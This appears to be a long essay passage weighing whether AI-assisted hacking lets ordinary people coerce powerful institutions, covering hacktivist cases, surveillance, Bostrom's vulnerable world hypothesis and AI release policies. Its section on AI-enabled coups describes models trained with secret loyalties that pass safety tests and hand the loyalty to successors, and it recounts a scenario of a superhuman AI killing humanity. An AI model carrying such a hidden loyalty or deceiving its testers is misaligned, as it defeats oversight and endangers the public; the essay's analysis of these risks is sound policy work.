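If the designer threatens £10 million of damage and the ministry thinks there is a 50% chance she will cause it, complying with her demand is worth up to £5 million to the ministry, provided it is sure she will keep her word. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that she, or someone who has copied her method, will cause the damage even if it complies, complying is worth only £1 million.

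Wide access to AI makes this problem worse. Suppose 20 unconnected groups each have a 5% chance of breaking in this year, and a second break-in would add little to the damage of the first. The ministry's total risk is about 64%. If it satisfies one group completely, the risk falls to 62%. With £10 million at stake, that reduction is worth about £190,000, compared with £500,000 if there were only one group. Giving in would also encourage the other 19, some of whom may want benefits cut further. Having many potential attackers therefore makes an attack more likely but gives the ministry less reason to do what any one of them asks.

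The numbers are more favorable to deterrence, in which a threat stops somebody from acting. The commenter's "threat-value" is a form of deterrence. Nobody has to negotiate, and a ruler who abandons a cruel plan for fear of retaliation doesn't have to admit it. But deterrence works only if the ruler believes that retaliation depends on what he does. If amateurs attack the ministry regardless of its policies, the attacks give it no reason to change them.

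### Why announcing a hack weakens it

A government can parade its missiles because seeing them doesn't enable a rival to stop them. But if the designer tells the ministry which flaw she has found, its staff can repair it by the evening, and if she gives no details, they may not believe her. Borghard and Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, point out that even a state may have no suitable cyber operation ready when it wants to retaliate, and that the effects of one are uncertain. Real Instituto Elcano's *Coercion and Cyberspace* similarly describes cyberspace as having advantages for attack but obstacles to successful coercion.

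War on the Rocks, an online national security journal, has published a proposal for states to make threats with zero-days, though according to the proposal, most attacks don't use them. Announcing a threat is also a problem for an attacker who relies on a stolen password, since the owner can change all the passwords.

Hacking has seldom won states visible concessions from their rivals. Benjamin Jensen, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness reviewed how states used hacking to coerce rivals between 2000 and 2014. According to a summary by The IT Law Wiki, disruption and espionage produced no observable change in the targets' behaviour in the near term. Attacks that degraded the target's systems occasionally won concessions, usually when the United States was the attacker. A review like this can miss quiet concessions, or threats that worked so well that no attack followed. But these states also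 had intelligence agencies, and often armies and trade sanctions, which an amateur group would lack.

*On Cyber Coercion* (Sharp, 2017) uses the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to examine whether hacking can make a victim comply. Hackers whom the American government linked to North Korea published the company's private emails and demanded that it withdraw a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The demand succeeded only briefly. Sony cancelled the release, but only after the hackers had also threatened violence against cinemas and the big chains had refused to show the film. Within days President Obama criticised the decision, and Sony released the film online and in several hundred independent cinemas.

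Ransomware is the best counterexample. Anonymous criminals regularly make companies pay, and Colonial Pipeline paid about $4.4 million in 2021. These criminals do the damage first and then charge to undo it, so they don't need to announce a threat beforehand. They also ask for money, which a company can pay quietly and may cost it less than another week of lost business. Gangs that want to be paid again have a reason to keep their promises. A demand to change a law is different, because ministers would have to give way in public and keep defending the new policy every year afterward. In 2025 the British government announced plans to ban public bodies from paying ransoms, partly to make them less attractive targets.

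AI might help hackers prove that they can break in at will without revealing how they would do it next time. For example, a group could leave a harmless message on the ministry's internal website every month, using a different flaw each time. Cheap AI agents make this more plausible than it was when each break-in took a skilled person weeks. The tactic would still work only if the ministry's defences stayed weak despite the public attention, and the ministry would have a strong reason to buy better ones.

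### Belarus, Hacking Team and Anonymous

The Belarusian Cyber Partisans came closer than almost anyone to using hacking as a bargaining tool. Exiled and underground technology workers formed the group after Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in the disputed presidential election of 2020. In January 2022 they encrypted servers and databases belonging to the state railway, which was carrying Russian troops and equipment into Belarus. They said they had left the safety systems alone, and offered to restore everything if the government freed 50 political prisoners who needed medical care and kept Russian troops out of the country.

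The attack was well designed as coercion because it had a clear demand and the group could undo the damage. Passengers temporarily could not buy tickets online, and the group claimed to have slowed freight. But the government did not free the prisoners, and a month later Russian forces invaded Ukraine from Belarusian territory. Railway workers then sabotaged signalling equipment by hand, so it is hard to tell how much of the later disruption to military trains the hackers caused.

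In September 2025 Belarus did free 52 prisoners, after talks in which the United States agreed to lift sanctions on the state airline. The United States could offer Lukashenko relief he wanted and credibly threaten to withdraw it. The Cyber Partisans could offer only to return what they had taken from the railway. The railway had backups, and the government cared much more about Russian support than about ticket sales.

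The Cyber Partisans had earlier copied passport records, police files and recordings of tapped phone calls. They used this material to identify officers and informers, and journalists could use it to investigate the regime. The courts declared the group a terrorist organisation. Exposure embarrassed officials and probably frightened some, but Belarusians had no fair election in which to remove the government.

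Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, suffered far more from exposure. A hacker calling himself Phineas Fisher wanted to stop it from helping governments spy on their critics. In July 2015 he published about 400 gigabytes of its emails, invoices and code, which documented sales to countries such as Sudan and Ethiopia. The company asked its customers to suspend use of the software. The next year the Italian government withdrew its general export licence, so it needed separate permission to sell to each country outside Europe.

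Phineas Fisher later boasted that a hundred hours of work by one person had undone years of work by a rich company. For a while this was nearly true, and it is the best evidence in these cases for premise 4. But Hacking Team survived until 2019, when new owners merged it into a company called Memento Labs. In 2025 the security firm Kaspersky linked new spyware to Memento. The leak also revealed unpatched flaws in Adobe Flash, a program then on most home computers, and within days criminals were exploiting them against people who had nothing to do with spyware.

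Anonymous, a loose online movement that anyone could claim to belong to, tried both disruption and exposure within a few months. In December 2010 PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic cables. Supporters of Anonymous flooded the companies' websites with traffic to punish them and make them reconsider. A British court later heard that the attacks had cost PayPal £3.5 million. PayPal released the money in the WikiLeaks account but kept the account closed. American prosecutors charged 14 people, and British courts jailed others. The attacks did not get the donations restored, but a lawsuit did in 2013, when Iceland's supreme court ordered Visa's local partner to process them again.

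In February 2011, people from Anonymous published tens of thousands of emails from HBGary Federal, a small American security firm whose chief executive had said he could identify the movement's leaders. The emails included a proposal to discredit WikiLeaks and its supporters. The chief executive resigned that month, and Palantir, a much larger firm involved in the proposal, apologised and cut ties with HBGary.

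### Disruption and exposure

In these cases, exposing secrets achieved more than disrupting services, partly because of the five conditions. If hackers knock out a website, the harm ends once the owner restores it, so the owner has good reason to wait rather than give in. But a company can't make published secrets private again, and its reputation is harder to restore than a website.

But exposure mostly works without coercion. Once Phineas Fisher had published the files, he had nothing left to offer Hacking Team in return for good behaviour. It was the Italian government that changed the company's position, by restricting its exports. HBGary's boss resigned because clients and partners read the emails. In both cases the hackers gave information to people who already had power over the target, but in Belarus there were no such people. Exposure therefore gives ordinary people the most leverage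 where courts, regulators or voters can act on what they learn.

Four hand-picked campaigns can't establish a general rule. Leaks become famous because they have consequences, and nobody keeps count of the stolen files that drew no interest. The comparison between Hacking Team and the payment companies is also uneven, because a small firm in a disreputable business is easier to ruin than Visa.

AI could make exposure more effective by finding the few pages that matter in a large leak. It could also make leaks easier to deny. If anyone can produce a thousand convincing fake emails in an afternoon, a minister can dismiss the real ones as fakes until somebody authenticates them.

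### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On the night of 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected an attempt to get into its systems. The department pays pensions and benefits to millions of people and spends more than any other in the British government. It took a range of online services offline as a precaution and confirmed two days later that the incident was a deliberate attack, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack*.

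Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says that by 30 November claimants of universal credit, pensions and disability payments were unable to make or update claims online for a fourth day. The DWP said regular payments were continuing as normal. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) reports that some claimants said their payments were missed or late, and that 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines. IBTimes UK reports that the DWP promised not to penalise anyone who missed an appointment because of the attack, though penalties it had already processed would still apply.

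The evidence that AI was involved is thin. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI tools, and later in the same answer said the government was "confirming" it. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself, and that his office did not confirm that AI was involved. As of 1 December, the services were still down, the government had named no suspect, and the DWP had found no evidence of lost customer data.

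No public report by then mentioned a demand, so we can't tell from this attack whether hacking can extract concessions. The attacker may have wanted data, money or disruption, and may have been a state. But the attack does show that attacking a powerful institution can hurt the people who depend on it. The department lost some working time and reputation, while benefit claimants, who had far less to fall back on than any minister, couldn't report changes in their rent. If our web designer had done this to protect disability benefits, she would have locked out the people she wanted to help.

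The government responded by trying to make itself harder to attack. Burnham ordered an investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI and called for international safeguards, including keeping AI away from "bad actors". If governments agreed on strict rules of that kind, ordinary people might lose some of the access that premise 1 requires.

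### Answering with surveillance

Elites can also respond to a threat from the many by watching them. Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) compares the spread of AI with the period after the attacks of September 2001. In response to nineteen hijackers, the United States funded new surveillance and tightened airport and border security for hundreds of millions of innocent people. The essay argues that, in hindsight, the country overreacted, but most of the measures are still in place. It warns that if people get offensive tools faster than society can build defences, publishing powerful models too eagerly could bring about the surveillance state that open-source enthusiasts fear. It does not support banning open models, because they will be an essential check on monopoly.

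The best evidence that surveillance works comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. This is the research Etzioni cited, which found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. Unrest often dies down by itself, so a fall in protests after these purchases could be a coincidence. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at the effect of good weather, which tends to bring protesters out, and found that it did so less in places that had bought more of the technology. They also found that the firms that won these contracts after unrest went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers.

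In later work on exports, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial-recognition AI from China, particularly in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in purchases of American AI. The export study shows who buys the technology, so it is weaker evidence that the technology works than the weather comparison is.

Surveillance has not made protest useless even in China. In November 2022 crowds in several cities demonstrated against pandemic lockdowns, and within two weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. The virus was spreading fast and the economy was suffering, so the protests may not have been decisive. Police later tracked down some participants, reportedly using phone data, so surveillance that fails to prevent one protest can still make people afraid to join the next.

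Facial recognition doesn't catch a hacker working from abroad, which is one reason hacking appeals to exiles like the Cyber Partisans. But most people who want to influence their government live under its rule. If an anonymous attack gives the authorities an excuse for more surveillance, it may harm neighbours who would rather have marched. A march also meets the fifth condition of coercion, since it shows how many people agree.

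### Power that needs no threat

Counterpower includes the ability to act without the powerful as well as the ability to harm them, and acting without them mostly avoids the problems of coercion. Quigley defines defensive strength as the ability to say "No" to an order and sustain that refusal. Encryption gives ordinary people something like that. A journalist whose messages only the recipient can read doesn't need to threaten anyone, and her encryption still works if she announces that she uses it. Encryption also protects people better when more of them use it, because a government learns little from seeing that someone has an encrypted messaging app if everybody has one.

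Governments can still put pressure on the companies that provide encryption. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for online backups to new British users, after the government had demanded access to such data. Nobody had broken the encryption, but users who relied on this one company lost the feature when its legal position changed, much as subscribers can lose access to an AI model.

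Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, cites the photocopier as an earlier tool that favoured dissidents. Soviet dissidents used copiers to spread forbidden writing, and Daniel Ellsberg used one to copy the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. Makers later added marks that can link a printout to a particular machine, so the technology can also be used against dissidents. Stanley hopes AI will let reporters and citizens analyse amounts of government and corporate data that were once too large for them.

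The Panama Papers show what such scrutiny can achieve and how much work it used to take. In 2015 an anonymous source gave journalists 11.5 million documents from a law firm that set up offshore companies, and several hundred reporters spent about a year on them. Two days after they published in April 2016, Iceland's prime minister announced that he would step aside, because the files had linked him to an undeclared offshore company and thousands of people had gathered outside parliament. An AI model might now do much of the first reading in days, but it couldn't have provided the crowd or a parliament that had to respond to it.

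Much useful scrutiny doesn't require a leak. The townspeople in the online discussion, for example, would pool shopping receipts that already belonged to them. If the town had another shop, a supermarket that overcharged would have to lower its prices or lose customers, because it couldn't fix the problem with a software update or by calling the police.

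## Whether dangerous tools in everyone's hands make people safer

If all four premises were true, ordinary people could hurt the powerful badly enough to win concessions from them. But a person who wanted to hurt as many strangers as possible would have the same tools, and people's safety would depend largely on how much harm he could do before somebody stopped him.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called for wide access to advanced AI for the sake of a "balance of power". In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute compares this to the American argument that good people with guns stop bad people with guns. He points out that strategists spent their careers working to keep a nuclear balance stable between two superpowers, while Zuckerberg's balance would involve 8.3 billion people.

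Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats. Wroe infers that a strategy that needs this exception can't be very reliable against hacking either. That doesn't follow, because society might survive thousands of hacks but not one engineered pandemic. The exception is hard to put into practice, though, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards, including those on biology.

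### One weapon is enough

The author of *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues for central control of dangerous AI in five steps:

1. Advanced AI could plausibly let people make cheap and enormously destructive weapons.
2. The cost of training such AI falls quickly, so more people can afford it each year.
3. Nobody can defend against some of these weapons at a bearable cost.
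4. Fear of retaliation can restrain a few countries, but it stops working as the number of holders grows.
5. One such weapon, in the hands of one person willing to use it, is enough for a catastrophe.

The author concludes that a central authority must get the dangerous capabilities first and keep them from everyone else. The most likely authority is the American and Chinese governments acting together, perhaps by taking over the whole AI supply chain. People could still use AI for purposes such as discovering medicines, if the authority had made sure the system would refuse to design a bioweapon.

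Step 5 makes the argument hard to answer with examples. The author accepts that cryptography shows a defence can be both strong and available to everyone. But the case for spreading AI for defence has to hold for every weapon, so a single exception would defeat it.

Step 3 is less well supported. The author claims that spending on defence must grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while attackers' spending grows only linearly. But if each kind of weapon requires one defence, the number of defences also grows linearly. It would grow exponentially if every combination of weapons required its own defence, since ten weapons can be combined in 1,023 ways, but the author doesn't show that this is so. The essay's examples support the weaker claim that attackers can often choose an attack that costs less than the defence against it. Releasing two diseases at once costs less than preparing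 for both, and a country with hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of missile interceptors could still lose a city to a bomb in a shipping container.

The commenter who praised threat-value had replied that a small group could harm the strongest but never defeat them. The author answered that a group could secretly develop several pathogens, each needing its own vaccine. Some threats might have no workable response. One is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which could make existing antibiotics useless. Another is a hostile superintelligence that a terrorist group built on purpose.

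An army might well survive such an attack, as the commenter believes, but that wouldn't help the millions who died. A plague would also be a poor check on elites, who could probably isolate themselves comfortably and get the first vaccines. A peasant with a gun was a threat to a knight because he could shoot the knight without harming the rest of the village.

The author also doubts that weapons gave the masses their political power. China had gunpowder in the ninth century and kept its monarchy for another thousand years. Quigley's followers could answer that early guns were too expensive and difficult for ordinary people to use. The peasant revolt that founded the Ming dynasty is harder for them to explain, because the peasants had enough force to overthrow a government but still ended up with an emperor.

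Central control would not be worth having if the controllers abused it. The author originally thought people would probably be all right, because AI would create so much wealth that a few generous rulers could keep everyone comfortable at little cost to themselves. Those rulers could also threaten to retaliate against any colleagues who tried to get rid of the public. The commenter replied that rulers often enjoy having power over others more than being generous, and that people without power can't count on staying comfortable. The author then admitted giving too little weight to rulers who actively want bad outcomes.

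### A one-in-a-million risk

Suppose each holder of a dangerous weapon independently has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it in a given year. The formula for repeated break-in attempts also gives the chance that at least one of *n* holders misuses it that year:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*

| Holders | Chance of misuse in one year | Chance of misuse in ten years | Chance of a successful misuse in one year if defences stop 90% of attempts |
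|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |

With a million holders, misuse can be more likely than not even if almost all of them are perfectly trustworthy. The last column shows that good defences help exactly as much as taking the weapon away from nine in ten holders.

Deterrence can lower the rate of misuse among people who are afraid of prison. A famous attack might raise it by inspiring imitators, in which case the holders' decisions wouldn't be independent. The formula also counts every misuse equally, whether it takes down a shop's website or kills a million people.

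The harm from ordinary cybercrime should therefore be measured by total damage rather than by the chance of at least one misuse, because criminals misuse hacking tools every day. One misuse a year on the scale of WannaCry would cost about $4 billion, which the world economy could bear. Victims can often restore their files from backups, and a patch written for one computer can protect millions of others within hours. A contagious disease, by contrast, keeps spreading after its maker has stopped work, and the deaths it causes are irreversible.

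In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a similar contrast between two imaginary weapons, either of which five semi-skilled people could make in a year. One is a bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, and Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction even if many groups could make such bombs. The other is a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release, and he thinks it would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

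No one knows whether AI will bring anything like that agent within amateurs' reach. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial did no better at the core tasks with AI than without it. The argument from one catastrophic weapon therefore supports caution about future biological capabilities, but it is a much weaker reason to keep today's hacking tools from the public.

### When only a few people have the best AI

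Keeping AI from the public creates a different danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how one person or a small group could use highly advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A president whose soldiers and officials were AI systems loyal only to him would not need other people's help to stage a coup.

A company's leader might do the same thing secretly. He could have a model trained to serve him while behaving normally in every safety test. If the army then bought the model to control its robots, the robots would pass inspection and later obey him instead of their commanders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call this a secret loyalty. It would be harder to remove if AI systems were building their own successors, because each model could pass the loyalty on to the next.

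Exclusive access is dangerous even if no model has a hidden loyalty. A few executives or officials might be the only people with access to AI that is better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could use it to gather power until nobody could stop them. Developers already have early access to their own best models, although no recorded evidence suggests that today's models could enable anyone to take over a country.

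For these reasons, the three researchers want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, and they recommend audits for secret loyalties. If a legislature and several rival companies have AI as good as the president's, he can't rely on outwitting all of them.

Using several suppliers makes it more likely that at least one has built a secret loyalty into its model. Suppose the chance is 5% for each supplier. An army that buys from one supplier has a 5% chance of depending entirely on a disloyal model. If it buys from three, and their loyalties are independent, the chance that all three models are disloyal falls to about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 14%. The army is better off with three suppliers only if the other two models can contain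 a disloyal one.

Sharing a model among several institutions is very different from publishing its weights. If ten institutions each gave 1,000 people access, 10,000 people would have it. At the yearly misuse rate of one in a million people, the chance of any misuse in a year would be about 1%, and a would-be dictator in one institution would face nine others with equally good AI. Extending access to ten million people would make misuse almost certain and might add little protection against a coup.

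Believers in counterpower may fairly object that elites run all ten institutions. This kind of sharing protects the public from one faction seizing power, but it does much less if the factions agree with one another. Rivalry between them could still give the public some protection, as it does when one billionaire's newspaper investigates another billionaire.

### Armouring the sheep

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, would rather make people harder to hurt than decide who may hold weapons. In his essay "My techno-optimism", a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, he calls for speeding up protective technologies, preferably without putting anyone in charge of them (Fortune, 2023). He calls this "d/acc", in which the *d* stands for defence and decentralisation, among other things.

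In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin uses the idea to criticise a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a superhuman AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread quietly before it triggers them. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains astonishing powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He thinks that if the best AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best should be able to put air filters and sensors in buildings.

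Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, telling infected people immediately by a factor of three, and modest improvements to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these make 18, and he estimates a reduction of "perhaps 10-20x". A disease dies out when each infected person passes it on to fewer than one other on average. Measles, among the most contagious diseases known, is usually said to spread from each case to 12–18 people where nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 would bring that down to one or less, so measles would stop spreading or nearly so, but dividing by 10 wouldn't be enough. The factors are rough guesses, and they multiply like this only if almost everyone adopts all three measures.

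He is more optimistic about software. He expects that once good tools for finding flaws are public, developers will find all the important flaws before releasing a program. This resembles the late stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which extra searching helps the defender. To protect people from extremely persuasive AI, he wants everyone to have a slightly weaker AI on their own device that is loyal to them and checks what they are told.

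These defences would work only if no single AI controlled local security forces, hacked every country's systems at once or dominated what people read. Buterin therefore wants capabilities to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power. But he doesn't think that being open source alone justifies speeding up the most advanced AI, and he would still like to slow superintelligence down, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

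The main objection is that people won't build the defences in time. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion started by Kokotajlo (2025), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Project Glasswing is better evidence for his point, because its members tried hard to get ahead of attackers and patching still fell far behind.

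Kokotajlo argued that the leading AI might be so far ahead that even a good rival six months behind would lose. Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, replied that six months might not matter much if a takeover needed a lot of new physical infrastructure, because it would then take years. Another participant doubted that rivals would do much to check one another, since even hundreds of companies would train their models with similar methods and data. That similarity would also make it riskier to assume that the army's three suppliers are independent.

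Buterin recommends protecting potential victims over hunting down every attacker. Kokotajlo agrees in principle, but points out that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, because it isn't feasible for everybody to wear body armour. The author who argued for central control rejects Buterin's approach, d/acc, altogether, because a single cheap weapon that nobody can stop would defeat it. Buterin has said in an interview that one field favouring attackers wouldn't by itself make the approach fail. That is reasonable if the damage in that field is limited, but it's hard to see how excellent software security would make up for having no defence against mirror life.

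### Watching everyone

Bostrom's paper is about what to do if such a weapon exists. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn that you can't put back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless societies change how they govern themselves. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. No known hack has caused harm close to that scale.

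He asks readers to imagine that anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Most people would never have used such a bomb, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. In today's population that would be more than 8,300 people. (This is a share of the population, whereas the one-in-a-million figure in the table is a yearly rate.)

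Persuading some of these people to change their minds would achieve little. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5–10%, because for many possible weapons the remaining half would still be more than enough. Similarly, under the misuse formula, halving the rate of misuse among ten million holders lowers the yearly chance of at least one misuse only from nearly 100% to 99.3%.

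Bostrom concludes that only very effective policing could reliably stop attacks of this kind, and that some countries would have to be forced to adopt it. He describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings as they come in, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's income. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning.

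The main objection is that a system able to stop any small group from preparing a massacre could also stop one from organising against the government. Bostrom admits this. He says that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a captured world government might never let anyone show that there was a better way. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers, and he regards the hypothesis itself as unproven. A dictator with both Bostrom's panopticon and the AI armies described in *AI-Enabled Coups* would have almost everything he needed.

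Buterin also objects that in a world without one dominant power, countries wouldn't trust each other to run such a system, and that a hostile AI might take it over and use it to attack.

Even an honestly run system would make a lot of mistakes. If it watched 8.3 billion people and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of them, it would flag 8.3 million innocent people, about 1,000 for each of the 8,300 plotters. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To stay within that ratio, the system could flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

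Some critics deny that the danger is serious enough to justify any of this. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that Bostrom needn't assume technology will keep advancing. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. The shortage of would-be mass murderers is reassuring when each can do limited damage, but much less so if one success would kill billions. Bostrom notes that both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground, and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

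Bostrom suggests some less drastic kinds of policing, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. These measures would restrict a physical step that an attacker might need, no matter who has the AI model. They would do little to stop hackers, who already own the computers they need.

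### Four ways to release a dangerous model

A developer or government with a dangerous new model has to decide who gets it. Each of the main options reduces one danger but increases another.

| Policy | Who gets the model | Danger it lowers | Danger it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone, immediately | A small group keeping the capability to itself, or cutting others off | Misuse by rare malicious people, with no way to recall the copies |
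| Delayed open release | Selected defenders first, everyone some months later | Attacks through flaws that defenders can repair during the delay | Abuse of the early users' advantage, then misuse by the public |
| Vetted access for defenders | People and organisations that pass a check | Misuse by the public | The vetter's power over everyone else, and attacks on defenders who are left out |
| Central control | One government or a small coalition | Misuse by individuals and small groups | A coup or permanent oppression, and the harm from one theft or mistake |

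The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Delaying the release of an AI that can hack is useful because developers can patch software in the meantime, though the delay doesn't help owners who never install the patches. A four-month delay wouldn't help much against a new disease if nobody could develop and distribute a vaccine in that time.

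A single developer can't create such a delay. If an American company waits a year and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model after six months, the public gets the capability after six months. Central control requires even wider cooperation, since the controllers would have to stop everyone else from training a comparable model.

Vetted access needs less agreement and limits how many people have access. It is roughly how Anthropic and OpenAI have released their strongest hacking tools. It does little to prevent a coup if a single company decides who passes, because the company can favour its friends and always has the model itself. Independent vetters and several competing developers would reduce that danger. So would admitting more hospitals, town councils and investigative reporters, though that also adds people who might misuse the model or have their passwords stolen.

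Open release gives the public the most independence, but it can't be undone. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help design a plague, it can't get them back, whereas a developer that has approved too few users can admit more later. This is a reason to start with restricted access when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. It doesn't justify restricting the model forever, because a company that benefits from being the only one with a capability can always find another risk to investigate before release.
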